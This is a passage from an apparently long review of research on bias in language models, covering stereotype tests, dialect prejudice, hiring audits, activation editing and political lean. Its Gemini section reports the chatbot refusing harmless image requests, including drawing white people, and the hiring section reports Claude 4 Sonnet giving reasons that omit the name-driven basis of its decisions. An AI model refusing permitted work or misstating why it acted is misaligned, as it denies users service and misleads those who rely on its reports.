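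They adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair words with groups. In the version for models, the model gets a list of words and has to write one of two labels next to each. With the names Julia and Ben and a mixture of wedding and office words, the score is

bias = (share of Julia's words that concern weddings) + (share of Ben's words that concern the office) − 1

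If Julia gets five wedding words and two office words, and Ben gets the reverse, the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. A score of 0 means no pattern, and 1 means complete separation. Bai and colleagues ran the test on eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Llama family, and found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. In one response, GPT-4 assigned "white" to all eight pleasant words and "black" to all eight unpleasant ones. The models associated gay people with positive words, however, so not every bias ran against the less powerful group.

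In the preprint *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), researchers also had the models make decisions about pairs of people. GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a Black and a white job candidate, then had to recommend one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial one. It was more likely to recommend the white candidate as the executive. Such biases were weaker than those in the word test, and they shrank further when the models judged people one at a time. GPT-4 was generally favourable when asked about a single female student studying science, but when it had to assign a man and a woman to different subjects, it tended to send the man to science and the woman to the humanities. Separate yes-or-no answers can hide a slight preference that a choice between two people reveals.

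The preprint also reports that a one-point rise in the word-test score multiplied GPT-4's odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because GPT-4 did both tasks in a single prompt, so its word pairings could have influenced the decision that followed.

Later models show the same pattern. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* used the word test on medical subjects and found average bias scores of 0.45 for GPT-4o and 0.47 for DeepSeek's chat model, but 0.22 for a very small Qwen3 model. Bai and colleagues had also found more bias in larger models.

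The most likely explanation is that preference training teaches a model how to respond to questions that are recognisably about prejudice, but leaves in place many of the associations it learned from pretraining text. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, tested this by comparing Llama 3 70B before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. Its agreement with openly racist associations fell from 49.6% to 8.1%. But when it had to pair the words "black" and "white" with good and bad traits, guilt and innocence, or weapons and harmless objects, the share of pairings that put "black" with the bad option rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

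Sun and colleagues then examined the internal activations of a smaller Llama 3 model. The base version represented "black" and "white" in these prompts as ambiguous between race and colour, whereas the assistant version represented them mainly as colours. When the researchers inserted activations from a phrase plainly about race, the assistant's stereotyped pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. They infer that the safety training takes effect only if the model represents the subject as race.

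But the assistant may have been treating the words as colours rather than stereotyping people. "Black" has gloomy associations in English that have nothing to do with race, and many revolvers are black. When Sun and colleagues used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the assistant's rate dropped to 38.5%, a lean in the other direction. Bai and colleagues found weaker bias with African and Arab names than with the word "black", and none with Asian or Hispanic names. The most extreme scores therefore come from the test that is least clearly about people, and the decisions about job candidates are better evidence.

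### Judging people by dialect

Dialect offers a way to test for racial prejudice without naming a race or using an ambiguous word. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, used tweets in African American English, a dialect with its own grammatical rules, and versions of the same tweets in standard American English. One writer "be so happy" on waking from a bad dream, for instance, and the other "is so happy". The researchers fed each text to a model and measured the probability of various adjectives as descriptions of the writer. For an adjective x and matched pairs of texts,

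association(x) = average of log [ P(x | dialect text) / P(x | standard text) ]

Across 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, the adjectives that the models associated most strongly with speakers of African American English included "lazy", "stupid" and "dirty". These adjectives were less favourable than the ones that white American students chose for African Americans in 1933, in the first of a series of studies of stereotypes. Yet when the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 explicitly about African Americans, the top adjectives were all positive, such as "brilliant".

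The models also tended to match speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they convicted dialect speakers in 68.7% of cases and speakers of standard English in 62.1%. When told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of dialect speakers and 22.8% of standard English speakers. Courts don't decide cases this way, so these figures measure the models' prejudice and do not predict verdicts. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and garbled text, and found that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the results.

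Preference training widened the gap between the models' open descriptions and their associations with African American English, mainly by making the open descriptions more positive. The researchers rated the adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The open descriptions rose from 0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5, which was trained with human feedback, while the dialect associations barely moved, from −1.15 to −1.03. Hofmann and colleagues point out that common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the dialect and standard English equally. Some of the feedback may even teach models to favor standard English, since *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which reward models often preferred it to African American English.

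*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used 2,019 of the same pairs of tweets to test newer models from 2024 (Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model). The models still rated tweets in African American English as less intelligent, polite and articulate, and as more aggressive. The gap grew when a model saw both versions side by side, much as it had in Bai and colleagues' comparisons. Training a Llama model to give both versions the same score narrowed the gap on some traits when it rated tweets separately, but did not consistently do so in side-by-side ratings.

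There is less support for the contrast between open praise and hidden prejudice. *Aligning to What?* (2025) found that every model it tested described African Americans unfavourably even when the prompt named them. Kondapally and colleagues found that telling a model which dialect it was reading made the bias worse, although naming a dialect is not the same as naming a race.

### When a correction overshoots

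The best-known case of overcorrection involved Google's Gemini chatbot in February 2024. Image generators had tended to draw white men when users asked for a doctor or a chief executive, so Google tuned Gemini to show a range of people. Users soon posted Gemini's pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms from 1943 and of non-white American founding fathers. Some also reported that Gemini refused to draw white people on request. Google paused the generation of all images of people on 22 February and restored it for some users that August.

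Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president at Google, attributed the failure to two faults. Google's tuning had not accounted for requests where showing a range of people was clearly wrong, and the model had become so cautious that it refused harmless requests.

The faults need different remedies. A request for "a doctor" doesn't specify race or sex, so a varied set of pictures fits it. But a request for a German soldier in 1943 implies historical facts, and a generator that varies race regardless will get them wrong. The refusals were unequal treatment. If Gemini would draw a Black couple but not a white one, it failed the same paired test that auditors use to detect bias against minorities. No one knows how often this happened, because the evidence came from users' screenshots rather than a systematic audit.

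### Do real group differences justify a stereotype?

A common objection to audits like these is that some of the stereotypes are true on average. In the human data that Choi and colleagues used, women rated themselves as more emotional than men in all 48 countries. If a user asks whether women report more anxiety than men, a model that says no in order to seem fair is wrong. Similarly, a picture of a hospital ward in which most of the nurses are women is accurate.

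The defence fails if the supposed fact is false. GPT-4o mini portrays women as younger than men, but the census shows no such age gap. Female celebrities on IMDb were 6.5 years younger on average than male ones, but their ages are not evidence about the ages of accountants. The examples from medicine are worse. *Same child, different risk*, a study of how models explain childhood obesity, cites research in which four commercial models repeated debunked claims about racial differences. *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models* compared the sex ratios in patient records written by seven models with the real ratios for 20 diseases. Five of the models differed significantly from the real ratio for at least 17 of the diseases. The exceptions included prostate cancer and pre-eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy, which can each affect only one sex.

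A model can also start from an accurate statistic and exaggerate it. Say 70% of the people in an occupation are women, and a model writes 100 stories, each about one person in that occupation. About 70 of the characters will be women if the model picks each character's sex at random in that proportion. But if it always picks the more likely sex, which is the best guess for any single story, all 100 will be women and no men will appear.

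Even an accurate statistic about a group is irrelevant when the model has better information about the person. Rickman's paired records described identical needs, so differences in the average health of old men and women could not justify summarising the records differently. Differences in crime rates between groups could not justify convicting a defendant because of a verb form either, since a court has to decide what that defendant did.

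Choi and colleagues' hiring test is harder to judge, because the models had no information about the candidate except sex. A small gap in ratings would be a reasonable guess about the average woman and the average man, but a poor basis for assessing an employee. A sensible manager would say there was not enough information. The models could not easily give that answer, because the prompt required them to rate every statement even if they were unsure.

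## Whom do models favour when they assess job applicants?

An employer would normally give a model a résumé and a job description, but Choi and colleagues did not. To test whether race or sex still affects the result when a model has this information, researchers have borrowed the résumé audit, which economists developed to detect discrimination by human employers.

### From job advertisements to prompts

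In an experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés under distinctively Black or white names. Résumés with white names received 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies and found a gap of 1.6 points. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) summarise both experiments and adapt the later one to language models.

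Gao and colleagues took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and made four pairs of applicants for each. The applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but different names. An employer would be suspicious of identical résumés under two names, but a model can assess both because it keeps no memory of earlier prompts. The prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

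The race gap is the paired gap defined earlier, with a "yes" counted as 1 and a "no" as 0, so only pairs with different answers affect it. Both applicants got the same answer in 94% of GPT-3.5's 24,024 pairs. Only the white-named applicant got a "yes" in 953 pairs, and only the Black-named applicant got one in 443. The gap is therefore (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names.

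### Results that point in different directions

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) reports the strongest preference for white and male names. Wilson and Caliskan tested embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can measure how similar two texts are. A recruiter could use one to retrieve the résumés closest to a job description. They added names to 554 public résumés, compared them with 571 job descriptions, and selected the closest 10% for each description. They ran 27 tests for each comparison between groups, one for each combination of three models and nine occupations. Résumés with white names were selected significantly more often in 85.1% of tests, and those with Black names in 8.6%. Men's names were significantly favoured in 51.9% of tests and women's in 11.1%. White men's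 names were favoured over Black men's in all 27 tests.

These percentages are shares of statistical tests, so they don't mean that a white applicant would be preferred 85% of the time. Wilson and Caliskan made more than three million comparisons, and with that much data even a small difference can be statistically significant.

In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), An, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 fictitious résumés on a 100-point scale. They drew each applicant's education, experience and skills at random from real-world data. Compared with white men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher and white women 0.22 points higher, but Black men scored 0.30 points lower. The researchers later tested four more models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their summary for VoxDev, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases*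 (2025), reports that all five models favoured women and most marked down Black men.

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024), eight models rated women higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants higher than white ones. The gaps were small, at most about 0.2 standard deviations. The researchers used real applications, including résumés and transcripts of video interviews, from 801 people who wanted to teach in a Texas school district. They changed names, pronouns and other cues to make eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four races and two sexes. The models then rated the applicants from 1 to 5.

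*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found larger gaps in the same direction, using up to 120 real résumés from IT workers. When the prompt described the employer, or told the model to be highly selective, interview rates were up to 12 percentage points higher for Black applicants than for white ones. Women also had an advantage over men, though usually a smaller one.

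Gao and colleagues compared 14 models released between 2023 and 2026. The table gives some of their results, with "none" where the gap was not statistically significant.

| Model | Applicants advanced in the race test | Race gap (points) | Sex gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 91% | 2.1 for white names | 1.9 for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | 25% | none | 5.8 for women |
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | 48% | 0.6 for Black names | 1.9 for women |
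| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 42% | 3.0 for Black names | 0.8 for women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (2025) | 44% | 1.0 for Black names | 2.1 for women |
| GPT-5.4 mini (2026) | 78% | none | none |
| GLM-5.1 (2026) | 65% | 1.6 for Black names | 0.7 for women |

GPT-3.5 was the only model to favour white names or men significantly. Gao and colleagues say that it reproduces the gap found among human employers, but this is true only of the difference in percentage points. Employers in Boston and Chicago called back applicants with white names 50% more often than those with Black names. GPT-3.5 advanced nearly everyone, so it accepted applicants with white names only about 2% more often, although it rejected those with Black names about a quarter more often.

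### How a small score gap changes a shortlist

Even a gap of 0.3 points out of 100 matters to applicants if it moves them across a cut-off. GPT-3.5 usually gave scores in multiples of five. Suppose that 1,000 white men and 1,000 Black men submit identical sets of résumés, and that an employer shortlists everyone who scores at least 80, including 350 of the white men. If the model scores 940 of the Black men the same as their white counterparts and the other 60 five points lower, the average for Black men is 60 × 5 / 1,000 = 0.3 points lower.

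The lower score doesn't change the outcome for most of those 60, such as those who fall from 90 to 85 or from 70 to 65. But if 14 of them fall from 80 to 75, 336 Black men make the shortlist, a drop of 1.4 percentage points. I chose these numbers to match what An and colleagues estimated for a cut-off of 80, which about 35% of applicants reached. At the same cut-off, Black women were 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass than white men, and white women 1.4 percentage points more likely.

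A stricter cut-off narrows the gap between two groups' pass rates in percentage points but widens it in relative terms. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and one group averages 0.1 standard deviations higher than the other. If 35% of the lower-scoring group pass, 38.8% of the higher-scoring group will, a rate 11% higher. If the cut-off is strict enough that only 5% of the lower-scoring group pass, 6.1% of the higher-scoring group will, a rate 22% higher.

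The choice of cut-off can change which group scores better. When Gaebler and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate the unaltered applications, Black and Hispanic applicants got the top rating of 5 more often than white applicants, but white applicants more often got a 4 or higher. The estimates are imprecise, and unlike the paired results, they could reflect real differences in qualifications.

### Why the audits disagree

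The audits' findings differ more on race than on sex. The chat models in these audits generally favoured women or showed no clear gap, apart from GPT-3.5 in Gao and colleagues' test. On race, the results range from a clear preference for white names to a clear preference for Black names.

One possible explanation is that retrieval works differently from scoring. Wilson and Caliskan's embedding models all derive from a Mistral base model and were trained mainly to match texts, so they may have kept associations from pretraining that preference training suppresses or reverses in chat models. None of these audits ran the same names and résumés through both kinds of system to test this.

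The retrieval result also depends on how common the names are. Wilson and Caliskan chose white names that appear about 5.5 times as often in web text as the Black men's names, to reflect the makeup of the US population. When they used equally common names, the models favoured Black names in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. The models may have been responding partly to how familiar a name was. That would still harm applicants with rare names, but the original result is weak evidence of a preference for white people as such.

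Gao and colleagues prefer an explanation based on model generations. They suggest that early models reproduced the pattern in their pretraining text, later training pushed models towards minority candidates and women, and the newest methods are bringing them closer to neutral. OpenAI's models fit this explanation, but GLM-5.1, the newest model in the audit, has one of the largest gaps in favour of Black names. The audit also includes only one model from 2023.

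Other audits of the same model cast serious doubt on the explanation. GPT-3.5 favoured white names and men in Gao and colleagues' test. In An and colleagues' test it favoured women and marked down Black men, and in Gaebler and colleagues' it favoured both women and minorities. The audits may have used different versions, since Gaebler and colleagues used one from January 2024 and Gao and colleagues date theirs to May 2023. But the jobs, names and prompts differed too, so we can't predict which way a model will lean from its release date alone.

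In Karvonen and Marks's experiments, the race gap depended heavily on the prompt. With a simple prompt, each of their four open models had an average gap of no more than about 2 points. When they added the employer's name, job locations and text from Meta's careers page, the gap for Mistral's model rose to about 11 points. They suspected that the page's language about diversity caused this, but similar gaps remained in three commercial models after they removed that language.

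Stricter selection may explain part of the increase. Mistral's model accepted 87% of applicants with the simple prompt and 40% with the realistic one, and a model that accepts nearly everyone has few chances to treat people differently. But stricter selection can't explain all of it. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted about 82% of applicants in both a simple test and a realistic one, yet the race gap was 1.4 points in the first and 7.5 in the second. Asking commercial models to give reasons before deciding removed most of the race gap, which came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10%.

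Realistic prompts therefore help to explain why some gaps are larger than others. They don't explain why models favour white applicants in some audits, because the models in Karvonen and Marks's realistic tests favoured Black applicants.

Names can also signal social class. If a model associates the name Latisha or Dewayne with a poorer family, what looks like a reaction to race may be a reaction to class. Class alone does not explain An and colleagues' results well, because Black women scored highest and Black men lowest. Karvonen and Marks also found a preference for Black applicants when they signalled race through membership of a college's alumni group instead of a name, though colleges differ in prestige as well as racial makeup. None of these audits tested the effect of class directly by comparing names associated with richer and poorer families within each race.

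Models' bias also depends on whether they choose between applicants or score them one at a time. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, had 22 models choose between a man and a woman for jobs in 70 professions. He showed each pair of CVs twice and swapped the names the second time. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and every model favoured women. When they scored the same CVs one at a time, women's average advantage was negligible. In tests for stereotypes, Bai and colleagues also found stronger bias when models chose between two people.

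The order of the candidates can matter far more than their sex. In *Fragile preferences*, a study of order effects, GPT-4o mini chose women 54.8% of the time in mixed pairs, but chose the candidate in its preferred position 92.8% of the time. Rozado's swaps prevent this from creating a false gap between the sexes, but an employer who showed the model each pair only once would often get a choice based on position.

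Outside hiring, models can instead disadvantage women and racial minorities. In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) asked GPT-4 and other models for advice about named people, for example in negotiations over a car. The advice was worse for names common among women and racial minorities, and worst for Black women. Yet the models that Gaebler and colleagues tested, including a version of GPT-4, generally rated women and minorities higher as applicants for teaching jobs. Developers may have trained models to avoid discrimination in hiring, where the risk is obvious, without changing how the models respond to names in other situations, but neither study tested this.

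### Anti-bias instructions and hidden names

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to discriminate. Every prompt in Karvonen and Marks's tests included one of four such instructions, from a brief reminder of the law to a long statement of principles. They worked well with simple prompts but not when the prompt included Meta's company description. Which of two instructions left the smaller race gap depended on the model. With an instruction that forbade discrimination for or against disadvantaged groups, the gap was 4.1 points for Mistral's model and 10.8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. With one about checking for hidden assumptions, the gaps were 14.9 and 5.4 points. Karvonen and Marks did not report results without an instruction, so it is unclear how much the instructions helped. Gaebler and colleagues added a reminder of official US guidance against discrimination to GPT-3.5's prompt, and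 similar gaps remained.

A model's stated reasons don't reliably reveal bias. Karvonen and Marks found 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name and pronouns changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or sex. In one case it accepted a military technician called Tamika Williams and described her skills as transferable. It rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker, partly because most of the experience was in government and the military.

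Employers can also remove names. When Rozado replaced them with neutral labels and gave each label equally often to the man and the woman, the models chose men and women equally often, as expected, since the names were the only sign of sex in those CVs. Real applications contain other clues. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns, colleges and other obvious signs from the teachers' applications, but a simple statistical program could still predict race and sex quite accurately. Removing these signs also changed selection rates little. This does not prove that the remaining clues biased the ratings, because some groups may have been better qualified.

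Karvonen and Marks tested one such clue by adding a line to each résumé about membership of a college's alumni technology network. Mistral's model accepted applicants linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, 7.6 percentage points more often on average than applicants linked to Georgetown or Emory. Removing names would not have prevented this difference, because the résumés would still have mentioned the college.

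Removing names can also change scores for everyone. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that a Gemini model rated one underqualified résumé lower when it had a name, regardless of whether the name suggested a man or a woman, or a Black, Hispanic or white applicant. A Claude model rated a well-qualified résumé higher with a man's or a woman's name than with none. An employer who removed names from only some applications could therefore create a new disparity.

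### Editing how a model represents race and sex

Karvonen and Marks's remedy changes the model's internal processing instead of its instructions. As a model reads, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Differences in race or sex often correspond to a direction in the space of these numbers. The method finds that direction and shifts the activations so that every applicant sits at the same point along it.

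1. Karvonen and Marks gave the model invented scenarios, such as hiring and credit decisions, about people from two groups. At each layer, they averaged the activations for each group. Call the averages r₁ and r₂.
2. They subtracted one average from the other, divided each number by its usual variation, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives u, the direction that separates the groups.
3. They found the midpoint between the groups along that direction, m = ½(r₁·u + r₂·u). The product r·u measures how far r lies along u.
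4. When the model read a real résumé, they replaced each activation v with v′ = v − (v·u − m)u. They did this at every token and in every layer.

For example, suppose activations average 3 along the race direction for white applicants and 1 for Black applicants, so the midpoint is 2. If a résumé's activation along that direction is 3.2 with a white name and 0.9 with a Black name, the edit moves both to 2 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Karvonen and Marks made the same correction for sex. They used the midpoint because setting the value to zero damaged Google's Gemma 3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

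In the realistic tests, editing reduced the average gap for each open model to less than 2.5 points, and usually to less than 1. Editing also worked on the alumni groups, even though the researchers had not used colleges to find the race direction. That suggests the models had been responding to the colleges partly as signs of race. These averages cover four anti-bias instructions, and some individual tests still showed larger gaps. With one instruction, the smaller Gemma 3 model's gap in favour of women rose from 3.6 to 5.4 points after editing.

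The edit also lowered scores on a general knowledge test, by 0.5 points or less for two models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the two Gemma 3 models. The smaller Gemma 3 model went from accepting 53.5% of applicants to accepting 67%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but this model accepted both Black and white applicants at higher rates, and removing the gap between them would not require raising both.

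The tests covered only Black and white applicants and men and women, and usually did not include detailed job descriptions. The method also requires access to a model's activations, which employers can get with an open model. Employers who use GPT-4o or Claude through an online service would need the developer to make the edit.

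## Do language models lean left or right?

On most measures, most language models come out left of centre, though the size of the lean varies a good deal. In some countries and languages, "left" and "right" describe the models' behaviour poorly. A hiring audit can compare two applicants with the same qualifications, but researchers measuring political lean need another point of comparison. They have used the midpoint of a questionnaire, the opinions of voters, the votes of parties and the speeches of politicians.

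### Questionnaires

The early evidence came from political orientation tests, which place people on an ideological scale based on how far they agree with a list of statements. In early 2023 Rozado reported that ChatGPT had scored left of centre on 14 of 15 such tests. OpenAI has replaced the model behind ChatGPT many times since, but newer models still score on the left.

In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave three questionnaires, ten times each, to 26 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral, Alibaba and others. On one of these, the Political Compass, which uses 62 statements to place respondents on an economic axis and a social axis, 96.3% of the models fell in the libertarian-left quarter.

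Seven of the models also took the tests with ten different wordings of the instructions. Differences between models accounted for at least 90% of the variation in the published scores, and differences in wording for less than 2%. A model's position relative to other models is therefore fairly stable across wordings. The midpoint of the scale could still be in the wrong place, because a questionnaire that shifted every model's score left by the same amount would produce the same percentages.

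The word "libertarian" is also misleading here. The models' economic scores on the three tests were closely correlated (above 0.9). But their scores on the Political Compass's social axis barely correlated with another test's scale of attitudes to authority (0.03), and correlated strongly with its scale of cultural progressivism (0.72). Most of these models are better described as economically left-wing and culturally progressive than as opponents of state power.

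Sakhawat and colleagues then had the models rate the political slant of 1,063 news articles. A model's position on the questionnaires did not significantly predict its mistakes. A questionnaire score may therefore be of little use in predicting how a model will handle other political tasks.

### Distance from public opinion

The midpoint of a questionnaire is a choice made by its designers. Santurkar and colleagues avoided relying on one by comparing models with what Americans told pollsters. Their measure, the Wasserstein distance, takes account of the order of the options, so confusing "a great deal" with "a fair amount" counts as a smaller error than confusing it with "not at all". For a question with N ordered options, let P₁, P₂ and so on be the running totals of one group's answers, and Q₁, Q₂ and so on those of another. The normalised distance is

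distance = (|P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + … + |P₍N₋₁₎ − Q₍N₋₁₎|) / (N − 1)

It is 0 when the two sets of answers are identical, and 1 when everyone in one group picks the first option and everyone in the other picks the last. Take an invented question with four options:

| | Share choosing each option | Running totals |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0 | 0.6, 0.9, 1.0 |
| Democrats | 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 |
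| Republicans | 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 |

The model's distance from Democrats is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.10, and its distance from Republicans is (0.5 + 0.7 + 0.5) / 3, or about 0.57. Santurkar and colleagues averaged such distances over many questions and subtracted the average from 1 to get the similarity scores described earlier.

A model can become less similar to both parties just by answering too consistently. If the model in the example always chose the first option, which is also the most popular among Democrats, its distance from Democrats would rise from 0.10 to 0.27, and its distance from Republicans would rise to 0.73. This probably explains part of why text-davinci-003, which nearly always picked a single answer, scored lower on similarity to both sides than OpenAI's base model. Only the larger drop for conservatives is evidence of a left lean.

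The nine models, all from OpenAI and AI21 and all now obsolete, differed from the American public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* (2023), a summary of the research, reports that newer models expressed approval of President Biden more than 99% of the time, while real polls were far more divided. It also describes models trained only on internet text as tending towards conservative views, but OpenAI's davinci matched liberals and conservatives almost equally well.

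Santurkar and colleagues do not think developers should try to maximise these scores, because matching public opinion exactly could be a bad goal. The models also represented some non-political groups poorly, including widowed people and those over 65.

### Votes in three parliaments

Parliamentary votes let researchers compare models with parties on real proposals rather than on statements chosen by a test designer. For *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) collected 2,701 motions from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain. They kept only the clauses that proposed something and told each model to vote for or against, with abstention also allowed on the Spanish motions. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, six small open models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Falcon and DeepSeek families,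 and one model made for Norwegian and one for Spanish. None is close to the current state of the art.

In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing parties and least with parties on the right, such as the Dutch PVV and Spain's Vox. But a model can agree more with one party than another without having any political preference. If a left-wing party votes for 80% of all motions and a right-wing party for 40%, a model that votes for every motion will agree with the first party 80% of the time and with the second 40% of the time.

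Chen and colleagues also used experts' ratings of the parties to place the models on an economic and a social axis, each running from 0 to 10. In the Netherlands, the models scored about 5 to 6 on the social axis, close to the Christian parties CDA and ChristenUnie, while the progressive parties scored 1 to 2. This result conflicts with the view that language models are culturally progressive. In Norway, the models were much closer to the progressive parties.

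A second experiment is better evidence of bias because a tendency to say yes can't explain its results. Chen and colleagues attributed the same motion to each party in turn and measured how the model's support changed. If a model supports 60 of 100 motions when no party is named and 52 when they are attributed to Vox, its score for Vox is −8 points. Most models became less supportive when the motion was attributed to a right-wing party, and GPT-4o mini did so strongly in all three countries. But Llama 2 often became more supportive whichever party was named, and the Mistral model became less supportive for nearly every Norwegian party.

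This is a paired test, since only the party's name changes. The name may be relevant information, though, because a vague call to "review" asylum rules probably means something different when it comes from a green party than when it comes from a nationalist one. Chen and colleagues had removed the preamble that might have made the meaning clear.

### Named politicians and companies

In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) wrote test sentences whose correct answer does not depend on the name in them. If a sentence says that financial disclosures revealed someone's undisclosed business ties, for example, the right label is "conflict of interest" whoever the person is. They inserted the names of 984 politicians, 1,200 companies and the world's countries into about 1,000 sentence templates for each task, and ran the completed sentences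 through 16 open models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Aya families. With three languages and four prompt styles, this produced 1.9 billion data points. They did not test closed models such as GPT or Gemini.

For each sentence, they calculated how favourable the model's labels were with a given name, subtracted the average for all names, and divided by the standard deviation across names. Politicians from the left to the centre averaged +0.040 across sentences, and those on the right and far right averaged −0.052. Donald Trump scored lowest of any politician (−0.87), and Jacinda Ardern, a former Labour prime minister of New Zealand, scored highest (+0.55).

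The average gap of 0.09 standard deviations is small for any one sentence, but it is consistent enough to separate the two groups of politicians clearly, with a Cohen's d of 0.96. However, these scores can't be used to tell how often a name changes the final label, because the standard deviation is itself tiny if names barely affect a model's answers. So although the audit is strong evidence of the direction of the bias, it is weak evidence of how much harm the bias does.

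Sex may also account for some of the gap. Women scored +0.075 and men −0.019, a difference as large as the political one. If the sample has more women on the left than on the right, part of the higher score for left-wing politicians is due to their sex. The bias also depended on the task. Far-right politicians scored slightly higher than everyone else on sentences about leadership.

The results for companies are hard to place on a left–right scale. Defence, pharmaceutical and property companies scored below average, which might fit a left-wing slant. But Google and Microsoft scored highest, and Western companies scored above those from poorer countries. Venezuela's state oil company and TEPCO, which ran the Fukushima nuclear plant, were among the lowest. Elbouanani and colleagues suggest that bad publicity in the training text explains those two scores, which seems more likely than ideology.

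### The language of Congress

Political slant can also lie in a choice of words. Republicans in Congress talk more about "illegal immigrants" and "government spending", and Democrats about "gun violence" and "voting rights". Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, used speeches from 2010 to 2022 to find the 1,000 two-word phrases most typical of each party. He then had models write policy recommendations on 27 topics and comments on 290 public figures, and counted the phrases. For each model he calculated

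score = JSD(model, Democrats) − JSD(model, Republicans)

JSD stands for Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of word frequencies differ and is 0 when they are the same. A negative score therefore means the model writes more like a Democrat.

All 20 conversational models had negative scores, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, an early Grok and several versions of Llama and Mistral. Six base models leaned the same way but much less. To check the method, Rozado applied it to a million articles from 48 news outlets, and the scores correlated at 0.80 with independent ratings of the outlets' politics.

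That check supports the method for ranking texts from left to right, but it does not establish that a score of zero is neutral. Rozado's RightWingGPT used only slightly Republican language, while its left-wing counterpart used strongly Democratic language. Rozado points out that the phrases Democrats favour may be more common in everyday English. If so, a model with no political lean would have a negative score.

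Three other measures in the same study had different weaknesses but mostly gave the same result. GPT-4o mini judged the conversational models' policy recommendations as mainly left-leaning and their comments as warmer about left-of-centre public figures than right-of-centre ones. The models also scored left of centre on average on three political orientation tests. Because four imperfect methods mostly agreed, the lean is less likely to be a product of any one of them, though two of the four used the same model as a judge.

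Rozado combined the measures into a ranking, in which a small Gemma model and Grok were the least biased and GPT-4o and two Gemini 1.5 models were among the most biased. The ranking compares the models only with one another, so it does not show how far any of them is from neutral, and all of them have since been superseded. Rozado found larger biases in instruction-tuned models than in base models, whereas Elbouanani and colleagues found smaller ones. The two audits tested different things, since Elbouanani and colleagues had models label finished sentences and Rozado had them write their own.

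### Sweden and Denmark

In Sweden, which has eight parties in parliament, a left-of-centre position can be close to that of the largest party. Before the country's September 2026 election, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tested how six models wrote in Swedish about 107 policy proposals, most of them from popular voting-advice websites. Each proposal was combined with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches and opinion pieces, and with a neutral, a positive and a negative framing, for a total of 148,302 prompts across the six models.

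Gemini 2.5 Flash then graded each text from +2 (only arguments in favour) to −2 (only arguments against). For each proposal, the researchers took a model's average grade on neutral prompts as its position and compared it with the parties' positions, which were coded on the same scale. The table shows the average distance between each model and each party across 97 proposals, so a lower number means closer agreement.

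| Model | Left Party | Social Democrats (centre-left) | Moderates (centre-right) | Sweden Democrats (nationalist right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.60 | 1.72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.72 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.75 |
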